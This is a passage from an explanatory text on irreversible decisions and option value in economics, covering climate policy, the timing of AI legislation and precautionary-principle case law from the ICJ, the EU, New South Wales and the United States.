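Companies face the same problem when they spend money that they can't recover. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel collapses, the owner can't sell the plant for close to what it cost. Business schools have traditionally taught that a firm should invest when the expected income from a project, discounted to today, at least equals its cost. Pindyck (1990) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that this rule is wrong when the investment is irreversible and the firm could make it later.

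His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so investing now has an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only when the price has risen, it has a 50% chance of a profit worth $773 in today's money, or $386 on average. It should therefore wait, and the flexibility to do so is worth $86.

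Pindyck compares the firm's position to holding a call option, which gives an investor the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists call the business equivalent a *real option*. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost. The factory therefore costs $800 plus $386, or $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 it is worth.

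The firm should build immediately only if construction costs less than $642. A factory at that threshold is worth about 1.7 times what it costs, so a firm that followed the traditional rule and invested whenever it expected a profit would often invest too early. Pindyck shows that a firm that fully hedged its income against the change in price would still make $300 by investing now, and would still do better by waiting. If the firm had to invest now or never, the traditional rule would be correct, just as the 44% threshold is correct for someone who can't wait.

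Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought this approach to a much wider audience. The book uses the same factory with all the sums doubled, so that investing now is worth 600 and waiting is worth 773. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates a Dixit-Pindyck value of 173 and a quasi-option value of 227 for this factory. It also shows that the Dixit-Pindyck value can be the larger of the two if a project would become more profitable with time even without new information, because that value includes everything the firm gains by postponing.

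The argument can also favor delaying environmental protection. A government that builds a treatment plant spends money it can't recover, so by the same reasoning it should require more than a small expected benefit before building.

### Estimates for a wild plant, a lake and a forest

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper includes a calculation for a wild perennial relative of maize that grows in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in western Mexico. Plant breeders hoped to use it to produce maize that farmers would not have to replant every year. Developing the land before anyone found the plant would have eliminated that possibility.

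They based the value of a cheaper maize crop on estimates of American supply and demand. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would bring a benefit, up to $7 billion. The future benefits averaged $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. An analyst who compared only these averages would expect to develop the land eventually, and would do it now if that brought any immediate advantage.

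The option value was $328 million, so developing the land immediately was justified only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. This hurdle is substantial, though only about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development. Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical, and the probabilities are assumptions, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the calculation than as an estimate of the land's value.

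Few studies have estimated the value of waiting in environmental decisions. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes one by Corrigan and colleagues on cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. They asked a small sample of 158 people how much they would pay for better water, and estimated how much compensation people would want for committing now instead of deciding a year later, when they would know more. This compensation came to more than 75% of the average amount people were willing to pay for options to improve the water. The irreversible step was paying for the clean-up, so the value of waiting counted against acting early to protect the lake.

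The OECD also describes work by Bulte and colleagues on whether to turn tropical forest in Costa Rica into farmland. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it, but that this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how fast its value will rise as forests become scarcer. So an official with limited time might do better to improve the estimate of the loss than to refine the option value.

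## When delay teaches nothing or causes permanent losses of its own

The 17% threshold holds only if a decider who waits one period learns for certain whether the project is harmful, and loses only the first period's yield of 10 because a harmless project can still start afterwards. If either condition fails, the threshold rises towards the 44% of the one-off case, and the decider needs stronger evidence of harm before holding back.

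### When waiting brings little information

Suppose a study has a 50% chance of settling the question. If it fails, the decider has the same estimate as before and has lost the first 10. At a 30% probability of harm, waiting is worth 21 if the study succeeds and 3 if it fails, or 12 on average. Going ahead now is worth 13, so the decider should start the project, even though waiting would be better if the study were certain to settle the question.

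The threshold is now 33%, because the loss that waiting is expected to avoid has fallen from 60 to 30. The threshold is still the cost of delay divided by that loss. If waiting never reveals anything, the threshold returns to 44%, because the decider gains nothing by waiting.

Studies can also give wrong answers. If this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not the project is harmful, it lowers the threshold from 44% to about 30%, only about half the drop to 17% that a perfect study would achieve. A slower study also lowers the threshold less. If the delay causes a loss of 15 instead of 10, the threshold is 25% even with a perfect study.

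Some questions may stay open however long people wait. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) saw little evidence that time was resolving the uncertainty about the social costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction, although researchers kept revising their assessments. In other cases, people can learn only if the activity goes ahead at some scale, so a complete halt prevents the learning that was supposed to justify it.

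Anyone who proposes waiting should be able to name the information they expect, when it will arrive and which result would change the decision. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) illustrates the last point with a planner who can pave over farmland now or later but can't turn a highway back into a farm. The more the planner expects to learn, the less they should pave now. But if every possible result would lead to the same choice, the planner has no reason to wait.

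### When the question is how much to do

Epstein showed that expecting more information can only strengthen the case for waiting before an all-or-nothing irreversible step, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk. But many decisions are about quantities, such as how much fuel to burn this decade. He found a more general condition for these decisions, under which expecting more information can either strengthen or weaken the case for holding back.

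One extra unit of the activity today changes the best result the decider can achieve later, by an amount that depends on what they believe by then. The prospect of more information spreads out those possible later beliefs, because the decider will end up more confident one way or the other, but it leaves their average unchanged. The decider should do less now if this spread lowers the average later value of the extra unit (which happens when that value is a concave function of the decider's probabilities), and more if it raises it (when the function is convex). If the function is neither, the answer depends on the particular information.

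Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this condition to a product that may turn out to be toxic. People use it in two periods, and the damage depends on the total amount they have used, minus whatever has decayed. Between the two periods, scientists report on how toxic it is. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of this report justifies using less at first only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their *absolute risk aversion*.

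Both terms describe how the value of consumption changes as people get more of it. If v(c) is the utility of consuming an amount c, then

absolute risk aversion: A = −v″(c) / v′(c)

absolute prudence: P = −v‴(c) / v″(c)

Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer, and therefore how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence measures how strongly a future risk makes them save today. A person may be risk-averse without being prudent, disliking a gamble but not saving more because of it.

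The condition compares two effects of better information. People who will know more can adjust their later consumption to the facts, so they can expect to do better and worry less about the future. This *wealth effect*, whose strength depends on risk aversion, is a reason to consume more now. But the same adjustment makes the future riskier as seen from today, because people will consume a lot of the product after good news and little after bad news. Prudent people prepare for that risk by consuming less now. Expected learning justifies early restraint only if this *precautionary effect* is stronger than the wealth effect.

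Economists often use a utility function in which a single number, γ, describes attitudes to risk. Risk aversion, A, is then γ/c and prudence, P, is (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption, so P is larger than 2A only if γ is less than 1. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them when γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the high historical returns on shares would take a value of around 30. That range is too wide to determine from the theory whether expected learning favours restraint or the opposite.

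In their simulations, the effect of better information depends on γ. With γ at 0.5, expecting a moderately useful signal rather than none cut optimal first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When they added an irreversibility constraint, so that people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, consumption fell below 2. With γ at 2 and no constraint, better information raised optimal first-period consumption. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, later concluded that the advice to preserve more flexibility when there is more uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because effects like these interfere with it.

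Fisher and Hanemann, writing with Urvashi Narain, counter that the condition on prudence is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. They also think that critics have misidentified the flexible choice. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product, and expecting to learn more can make it buy either more machinery or less. Narain and colleagues reply that the firm buys less if workers can easily replace machines and more if they can't, and that in each case its choice keeps open a wider range of possible output.

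They accept that the effect fails for a saver who cares more about steady consumption than about the total. Based on their simulations, they attribute this failure to the wish for steadiness rather than to risk aversion. They conclude that the effect holds if benefits add up over time, as in most cost-benefit analyses.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Gollier and colleagues sought a condition that guarantees the result across a whole class of cases, and failing that condition doesn't guarantee the opposite result in each case. In their own simulation with γ at 2 and the irreversibility constraint in place, better information reduced consumption over part of the range and increased it over another. The defence by Narain and colleagues also makes the effect harder to use in policy. If the flexible choice is sometimes the larger one, the effect no longer implies that a regulator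 should do less. The effect is safest to rely on where the choice is all-or-nothing, as with flooding a valley, and less safe where harm accumulates gradually and people can cut back later.

### When holding back destroys the opportunity

Waiting can also close off options. A company may disband the team that would have built the project, or a patient may die before a drug arrives. Suppose that a one-period delay has a 50% chance of destroying the opportunity in the running example. Waiting is then worth half as much as before, or

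15 × (1 − p)

This is larger than 40 − 90p when p is above 25/75, so the threshold is again 33%. If delay is certain to destroy the opportunity, waiting is the same as refusing permanently, and the threshold is 44%.

| What happens during the delay | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| The truth emerges and the opportunity survives | 17% |
| A study gives an answer that is right 80% of the time | 30% |
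| The truth emerges only half the time | 33% |
| The truth emerges, but the opportunity survives only half the time | 33% |
| Each has an independent 50% chance | 39% |
| Nothing emerges, or the opportunity never survives | 44% |

The risk of losing the opportunity also weakens the bad news principle. The later gain of 30 did not affect the original comparison because a decider who waited could still collect it. Its size matters once waiting might forfeit it. If the later gain is 300 instead of 30, a 50% chance of losing the opportunity raises the threshold from 17% to 76%, and even a 10% chance raises it to 44%. Supporters who stress how much a project could yield therefore have a good argument for starting soon if they can show that delay might end the opportunity. They need evidence for that claim, just as opponents need evidence of harm. "We will lose our lead" resembles this example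 if it means the end of the company, but not if it means a year's lost profits.

### Sunk costs against lasting emissions

Economists have argued most about irreversible losses on both sides in the context of climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits can't easily undo the emissions. Acting early, however, makes companies scrap working power plants and build new ones, and nobody can recover that money if the danger turns out to be small. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes why society may want to emit less today to avoid lasting damage, but may also want to invest less in pollution control to avoid waste.

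In earlier work that Pindyck summarises, Kolstad found that faster learning justified lower initial emissions if cutting them involved no sunk costs. If part of the cost was sunk, faster learning could justify either lower or higher initial emissions.

Pindyck's own models support delay. In one example, a government can permanently stop the emissions of a pollutant that never decays, at a sunk cost of $4 billion. If the government can predict exactly how the stock of pollutant will change, it should act immediately. If the stock fluctuates at random, it should wait until the stock reaches 6.7 million tons, or 16.2 million if the fluctuations are four times as large. This is because adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. Pindyck concedes that treating every cost of the policy as sunk may be extreme.

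Saphores and Carr's *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* also models a fluctuating stock of pollutant and a sunk cost of reducing emissions, but it finds that a government should cut emissions immediately if the uncertainty is large enough. One difference is that the fluctuations grow with the stock in this model but not in Pindyck's. Advice on timing can therefore depend on technical modeling choices that a minister would probably never hear about.

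The case for waiting doesn't depend only on sunk costs. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so those conditions can't be used to infer that expected learning calls for more action now. In a working paper of the same title, they ran an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less today if they expect better information. According to Saphores and Carr, Ulph and Ulph did not include irreversible investment. Permanence is a reason for restraint now only if bad news might make people want to undo what they have done. If cutting later emissions would be a good enough response, being unable to remove earlier ones makes little difference.

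Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, tried to measure which irreversibility matters more. In his model, governments first decide whether to cut emissions aggressively until 2020 or stay close to business as usual. In 2020, they choose whether to stabilise carbon dioxide at 450 or 550 parts per million. In the main case, there is a 10% chance that climate damage will be 7.8 times as high as otherwise, and governments learn whether it will be before they make the second choice.

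In an analysis that ignored this learning, early action appeared to cost more than delay by 0.51% of the world's 1990 output. Including the learning reduced the difference to 0.26%. The option value of keeping the lower target within reach was therefore about 0.25% of world output, or roughly $50 billion, which is half the apparent extra cost of acting early. The environmental irreversibility dominated in this case and in five of the nine variations that Ha-Duong tried. The option value did not change which first step was better in any of the ten cases.

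Option value favoured early action in six of the ten cases, but those were exactly the cases where delay was the cheaper first step. It favoured delay in the other four, where early action was already cheaper. The count is therefore less informative than it looks, because being able to adapt later reduces the cost of a wrong first step in either direction. The results for different adjustment times are more useful. When Ha-Duong raised the adjustment time of energy systems from 50 years to 200, the option value of early action rose to 0.63% of world output, because catching up after a late start became more expensive. When he reduced the adjustment time to 20 years, the option value became negative.

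Economists still haven't settled whether the two irreversibilities together favour acting early or waiting. Pindyck, in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, calls their net effect ambiguous, though he adds that the possibility of a catastrophe gives early action a separate value as insurance. According to a recent textbook, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favour acting early. This comparison is also useful outside climate policy. A regulator who expects an answer in five years should ask how much permanent damage could happen in that time.

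### Whether a new law is the irreversible step

The same symmetry applies to legislation. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) treats a new AI law as the costly investment and the power to pass it later as a real option. He argues that governments' often criticized slowness to keep up with AI can be a reason to wait, because legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. He says the value of a new rule should include its effect on regulators' future flexibility as well as its immediate benefits and costs.

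Rinehart argues that existing rules still apply to AI while lawmakers wait. He counts over 500 US federal documents that already bear on AI, including regulations and standards, and adds consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He recognises that companies want clear rules, but thinks hasty state laws could leave everyone worse off than the present uncertainty does. He wants any regulation of speculative risks to be federal, and considers detecting existential risks more important than preventing them.

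Much of this follows from the theory of investment. If a law would be hard to reverse and legislators will soon know more, they should pass it only if they expect more than a small benefit. The existing legal powers also make waiting safer. But the argument depends on the law being harder to reverse than the harm it is meant to prevent, and Rinehart offers no general evidence for that.

In the running example, suppose that a law would block the project for one period while regulators find out whether it is harmful. If the legislature is certain to repeal the law once the project proves harmless, passing it is the same as waiting, and the threshold is 17%. If the legislature would never repeal it, passing it is the same as refusing permanently, and the threshold is 44%. If there is a 50% chance that the law would stay in force even after the project proved harmless, the threshold is 33%, as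 it was when delay might destroy the opportunity.

So doubts about repeal are a good reason to ask for more evidence, but in this example they can't raise the threshold above 44%. The limit is higher when the law blocks something very valuable. With a later gain of 300, a 50% chance of failed repeal gives a threshold of 76%. Rinehart's argument is therefore strongest against broad prohibitions on useful technology, and much weaker against rules that do little harm while they are in force.

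A legislature can usually repeal a law it has passed, but repeal can be slow, and it doesn't return the money that companies spent on complying or help people who went without a product in the meantime. Pindyck cites the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, as a policy that commits society to a continuing flow of costs. The economist Charles Sims counts both sunk costs and political inflexibility as sources of irreversibility, and writes that together they often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. The United States wrote the prohibition of alcohol into its constitution in 1919 and didn't repeal it until 1933.

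Fourteen years of a bad law did serious harm, but people did reverse the law. No vote can bring back an extinct species or recall a file that strangers have already copied. On Verbruggen's scale, most laws are rigid, while the worst harms are at or near the irreversible end. A legislator should compare how reversible the law and the harm are in each case. If a company's hiring software discriminates against applicants, a later law can stop the practice and courts can compensate many victims, so waiting for a better-designed law may be sensible. If the harm is permanent and could happen before the legislature acts, keeping the option to legislate later is worth much less.

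That option can also lose value while legislators wait. An industry that grows up without a rule may become strong enough to block it, and customers may come to depend on products that the rule would restrict. Judge Breyer described a reluctance to tear down finished projects, which could then protect an AI system as easily as a road. A legislator who worries that a law will be hard to repeal should therefore also ask whether it will be harder to pass in five years.

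Rinehart's preference for detection is reasonable if warning signs appear while people can still prevent the harm and somebody has the power to act on them. A product recall, for example, works well when the first few failures are small and the manufacturer can reach the remaining products, but it is useless if the first failure is the catastrophe. Detection also requires people with access to the relevant systems and a duty to report what they find. Where existing law provides neither the access nor the duty, legislators may have to pass a new law before they can wait safely.

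## How much evidence international, European and Australian environmental law requires

A government that restricts an activity on incomplete evidence may have to defend the decision in court. Judges in several legal systems let governments act before harm is proved, but they require a minimum of evidence. This minimum is separate from the threshold probability. If a laboratory estimates a 20% chance of harm from its experiments and a campaigner guesses 20%, the threshold rule gives the same answer for both figures, but a court would normally let a regulator rely only on the laboratory's.

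### From proof of injury to plausible indications

In 1941, arbitrators ruled on fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that were damaging land in the United States. They held that a state must not let fumes from its territory injure another state, but this rule applied only if the case was serious and "clear and convincing evidence" established the injury. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, now recognises a duty that it traces to this ruling and that also covers harm that hasn't happened yet.

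The International Court of Justice set out the current duty on 23 July 2025 in *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. Advisory opinions don't bind governments, though lawyers treat them as authoritative statements of the law. The judges held that states must act with *due diligence*, meaning the care one can reasonably expect of a state in its circumstances. The care required depends on the probability and the seriousness of the harm combined. This resembles multiplying the probability (*p*) by the seriousness (L), but the judges gave no percentages.

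They did distinguish between strengths of evidence. A state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". If there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm, the state must take appropriate measures to prevent that harm. If scientists generally recognise that significant harm is highly probable, the standard becomes more demanding for every state.

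The phrase "plausible indications" comes from a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on governments that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies. Little was known about the effects of such mining, so requiring solid evidence would have excused almost any sponsor from taking precautions.

A government could probably meet its duty at this lowest level by investigating the risk, without banning the activity. The ICJ wrote that states "are required" to act on reliable evidence, but only that they "should" not delay because of scientific uncertainty. It also held that due diligence includes actively seeking the information needed to judge a risk, so a government can't escape the duty by commissioning no research. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or use the science may have an excuse. Whether a significant risk exists is an objective question, so a minister's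 opinion can't settle it either way.

Climate change was an easy case for this test because the judges found that greenhouse gas emissions were already causing significant harm. They adopted a low minimum for evidence, but how low is still unclear because they did not have to decide whether a faint or disputed sign would count as a plausible indication.

### Why Hungary lost the Danube case

The ICJ had been much stricter in 1997, in a case about dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a joint system of locks and power stations at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and Nagymaros, in Hungary. In 1989 Hungary suspended its work and then abandoned Nagymaros, fearing for its wetlands and Budapest's drinking water. It argued that a *state of necessity* excused its breach of the treaty.

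In its judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the Court agreed with much of Hungary's argument. It accepted that protecting the environment can be an essential interest of a state. It also wrote that vigilance and prevention are necessary because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation can do only so much. It still rejected the plea, for several reasons:

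- **The peril was not certain enough.** Necessity requires a "grave and imminent peril", and fear of a possible one is insufficient. A distant danger can count as imminent, but only if the state shows that it is certain and inevitable. The judges found the dangers that Hungary described to be mostly long-term and, above all, uncertain.
- **Hungary had other means.** It could have countered erosion below the Nagymaros dam by regularly tipping gravel into the river, and could have treated river water for Budapest. These measures would have cost more, but the judges held that extra cost did not decide the matter.
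- **Hungary had contributed to the situation.** It signed the treaty knowing the project's possible effects as scientists then understood them. It asked to slow the work down in 1983 and to speed it up in early 1989, a few months before suspending it.

Both countries had submitted a great deal of scientific material, and the judges declined to say whose was better. They reasoned that even serious uncertainty could not by itself establish that a peril existed.

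In *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, the majority treated the ecological risks as already known, though uncertain, when the countries signed the treaty in 1977. Herczegh (1997), dissenting, found this surprising. He objected that the judgment mentioned only the project's aims and presumed advantages, which he thought gave a picture far from reality. His criticism has some force. If the signatories couldn't have known how serious the damage might be, it is harsh to hold their signature against a government that learned more later.

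The 1997 and 2025 rulings are nevertheless compatible. In 2025 the judges described how careful a state must be with activities under its control, whereas in 1997 they decided whether a state could break an agreement on which its neighbour had already spent a great deal of money. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for breaking such an agreement. In 1997 the Court also told both countries to look again at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo power plant, and held that new environmental standards apply to projects already under way. So the irreversibility of environmental damage was a good reason to reconsider the project jointly, but it didn't entitle Hungary to withdraw from it. A government that expects to learn more about a project would do better to negotiate a right to suspend it before signing.

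### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

The European Union's leading case involved Pfizer, the only producer of an antibiotic that the EU banned as a precaution. Farmers had for years added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists had worried since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to people. On 17 December 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned four of these antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin.

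The evidence against the livestock antibiotic virginiamycin was incomplete when the EU considered banning it, as Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle*. Denmark had already banned the drug based on a report by its veterinary laboratory. According to the report, there was no acute threat because Danish doctors weren't yet using antibiotics of that class on people, but this could change. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk in Denmark and that the data did not justify a ban. It wanted measurements of how much resistance was passing from livestock before a full risk assessment was attempted. A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer. The committee said the study added nothing new, but the Council still approved an EU ban.

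Pfizer sued, arguing that the Council was pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court at the time, upheld the ban. It held that public authorities needn't wait for conclusive evidence or for people to fall ill, because having to wait would make the precautionary principle pointless. But they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified".

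The judges explained the reason for this minimum in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day about another of the four antibiotics. Nobody can prove scientifically that an additive carries no present or future risk, so a regulator could ban any additive if conjecture were enough. Sunstein made the same complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle. The judges required the risk to be "adequately backed up" by the scientific data available when the authority acted, even if the data didn't fully demonstrate it.

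Under the judges' approach, independent experts first assess, as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The political authority then decides what level of risk is unacceptable, which the judges called a "critical probability threshold". The authority may consider whether the effects would be lasting or reversible when it sets this threshold. Irreversibility can therefore justify acting at a lower probability, but the duty to produce scientific support remains.

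The irreversibility of antibiotic resistance counted heavily against Pfizer. The company argued that doctors in Denmark were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new drugs were on the way, and that resistant bacteria threatened only patients with weak immune systems. The judges replied that resistance is a "virtually irreversible phenomenon" and that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics available. The Council could therefore protect even drugs that doctors seldom used. This is in effect an argument from option value, since a rarely used antibiotic may become essential once bacteria resist the common ones.

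### The Commission's conditions

The judgments largely confirmed guidelines that the European Commission had issued two years earlier in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). They require an authority first to identify potentially dangerous effects and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Precaution becomes relevant if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but can't determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The concern may come from a minority of scientists, provided they are credible and reputable.

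The Commission did not require a minimum probability, so a low probability can pass the test if there is good evidence for it. The Commission cited a World Trade Organization dispute over growth hormones, in which the appeal judges ruled that a risk assessment need not be quantitative or establish a minimum degree of risk.

An authority that meets these conditions may still decide to do nothing, or to fund research or warn the public. If it imposes a measure, the Commission expects the measure to be:

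- proportional to the level of protection that the authority has chosen, and not aimed at zero risk
- the same for comparable situations
- consistent with measures already taken in similar areas where the science is complete
- based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including non-economic ones
- open to review as the science develops
- clear about who must produce the missing evidence.

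Proportionality requires authorities to consider milder measures that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure, though a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Precautionary measures are provisional, so they need to be reviewed, but they need not expire on a fixed date. They can stay in force while the science remains inconclusive and the risk is still too high for society to accept. Research must continue in the meantime, and the Commission warned, in discussing world trade rules, that governments shouldn't use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays in reassessing a risk. Without continued research and reassessment, a temporary ban could easily become permanent, and decision-makers would lose the chance to learn more, which made waiting worthwhile.

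For products that need approval before sale, such as drugs and pesticides, companies must do the scientific work to show that they are safe. For other products, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. An authority can shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule.

### How strictly do European courts apply the test?

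The minimum evidence requirement restrains regulators only if judges enforce it. The Court of First Instance checked only for "manifest error", misuse of power or a clear breach of the authorities' discretion. It held that authorities could act without an opinion from the responsible scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances, but let the Council do so in both cases. The committee had given no formal opinion on the rat study in Pfizer's case, and none on the product itself in Alpharma's. The judges were satisfied that the authorities knew enough from other sources, including research on related antibiotics. Segnana calls this "leniency" but thinks the overall approach is correct, because elected politicians, not scientists, should decide which risks are acceptable.

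In *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, Paskalev (2012) considers the Pfizer review rigorous. On his reading, the judges checked whether the Council's reasoning was valid and whether it had departed arbitrarily from the experts' advice. They did not decide whether its scientific conclusions were true, which they weren't competent to do. An authority that rejects its committee's opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. Paskalev thinks such reasons restrict what authorities can do later. For example, EU food safety officials supported a genetically modified potato partly because the antibiotics it might affect were unimportant in medicine. When the World Health Organization then listed those antibiotics as very important, the officials came under pressure to reverse their opinion, but they reinterpreted their own test instead and lost credibility.

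Both readings are reasonable, but a check on reasoning is weaker than a check on evidence, because a well-staffed authority can usually write a coherent justification for either choice. *Fact or fiction*, an article on a later pesticide case, criticises the EU's highest court for stating a demanding standard and then not applying it. The court held that EU law must give authorities enough information to assess a pesticide's risks to health, but according to the article it then tested only whether the rules were adequate in general. The lenient review protected a system for approving products in that case and a ban in Pfizer's. A regulator's win in court therefore shows that its decision was defensible, but not necessarily that it was right.

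### Telstra v Hornsby and the two preconditions

The clearest procedure comes from a dispute over a mobile phone antenna. Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, wanted to install a base station at a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb, to improve reception there. Residents feared that its radio-frequency energy would damage their health, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission. Telstra appealed to the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, where the chief judge, Brian Preston, decided the case in March 2006.

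As Estcourt explains in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings* (2014), Preston held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. If there is a threat but little uncertainty, the authorities should still prevent the harm, but they can do so under ordinary rules.

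To judge whether a threat is serious or irreversible, Preston listed these factors:

- how large an area it affects, from local to international
- how great the impacts could be, on nature and on people
- how much people value the threatened environment
- when the impacts would occur and how long they would last
- how complex and interconnected they are
- whether people could manage them, by means that are available and acceptable
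- how concerned the public is, and whether that concern is rational and has a basis in evidence
- whether the impacts are reversible and, if so, how long reversal would take and how difficult and expensive it would be.

Under the last factor, irreversibility is a matter of degree, much as it is on Verbruggen's scale. The public concern factor was important in Cheltenham because it allows a judge to consider fear without treating it as proof of danger.

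The residents did not meet the first condition. Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, stress that the threat must rest on objective scientific evidence. An expert appointed by the court and two engineers called by Telstra gave evidence that emissions from the antenna would be well within the Australian safety standard, which already included a margin for caution. Neither the council nor the residents contested this evidence or called experts of their own. The residents argued that the technology was too new for anyone to know its long-term effects, but uncertainty about those effects couldn't replace the missing evidence of a threat. Hungary had faced the same problem with the Danube. Preston allowed the appeal and Telstra got its permission.

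If the residents had met both conditions, the burden of proof would have shifted to Telstra. The decision-maker would have had to assume the threat was real unless Telstra showed that it did not exist or was negligible. The first condition is especially important because it prevents objectors from imposing that burden simply by raising a possibility.

Taken literally, the assumption goes further than the threshold rule would allow. In the running example, treating a 10% probability of harm as a certainty changes the value of going ahead now from 31 to −50. Preston softened the assumption in two ways. The decision-maker must weigh the assumed threat alongside other factors, so it doesn't automatically block the project. Any precautionary measure must also be proportionate, and its strictness should depend partly on how probable and serious the harm is. For example, a planner might approve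 a development in stages and monitor the effects of each stage before allowing the next.

Later in 2006, the New South Wales Land and Environment Court considered a threat with much better evidence behind it in *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others*. The environmental assessment for a proposed coal mine had left out the emissions from burning the coal. Justice Pain accepted the link between those emissions and climate change, and held that the assessment should have covered them. Her ruling required more information but did not prohibit the mine.

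Australian law gives less guidance on which measure to choose. Estcourt finds little to help planning courts decide what counts as a proportionate response, and wants more specific guidelines for coastal development. Victoria, for instance, told its planners to allow for a sea-level rise of at least 0.8 metres by 2100. A developer can work out how high to build from a figure like that, but not from a general instruction to be cautious.

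The table compares the tests. All are rules about precaution except Hungary's plea of necessity, which was an excuse for breaking a treaty.

| Legal test | Trigger | Minimum evidence | Who must prove what | Limit on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International duty to prevent harm (ICJ, 2025) | A risk of significant environmental harm | Plausible indications mean that a state can't disregard the risk; reliable scientific evidence means that it must take preventive measures | No general shift in the burden; states must seek out the information needed to assess the risk | Appropriate to the risk and to the state's means |
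| Plea of necessity (ICJ, 1997) | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | The peril must be established when the state acts; a distant one must be certain and inevitable | The state breaking its obligation must prove that the excuse applies | Must be the only means available, and the state must not have helped cause the situation |
| European Union (Commission, 2000; Pfizer, 2002) | Potentially dangerous effects that science can't yet fully assess | Adequate support in the available scientific data, beyond mere conjecture | The authority must show a scientific basis for concern; companies must show safety where products need prior approval | Proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent and open to review |
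| New South Wales (Telstra, 2006) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, together with scientific uncertainty about it | Objective scientific evidence of the threat | Once both conditions are met, the developer must show that the threat is absent or negligible | Proportionate to the threat, which need not mean refusing permission |

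## How United States law protects options: impact statements, species protection and injunctions

American federal law has no general precautionary principle like those that courts apply in Europe and New South Wales. San Francisco has adopted one worded much like the Rio Declaration's, but Congress and federal judges have mostly dealt with irreversible harm through narrower rules about timing. These rules are meant to ensure that someone examines the consequences before anyone takes an irreversible step, and they usually leave open whether a project should go ahead.

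Sunstein generalized this practice in 2006 when he proposed the *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*. Under this principle, regulators should spend money or take precautions, such as postponing a permit, to keep the ability to prevent irreversible harm later. He calls what they give up an "irreversibility premium". If the harm turns out to be minor, they lose only the premium.

Sunstein admits that the principle is vague, and it doesn't determine how large the premium should be. One possible limit is the Dixit-Pindyck option value, on top of the yield lost by waiting. In the running example, that option value is 8 when the probability of harm is 30%.

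### Studying a project before committing to it

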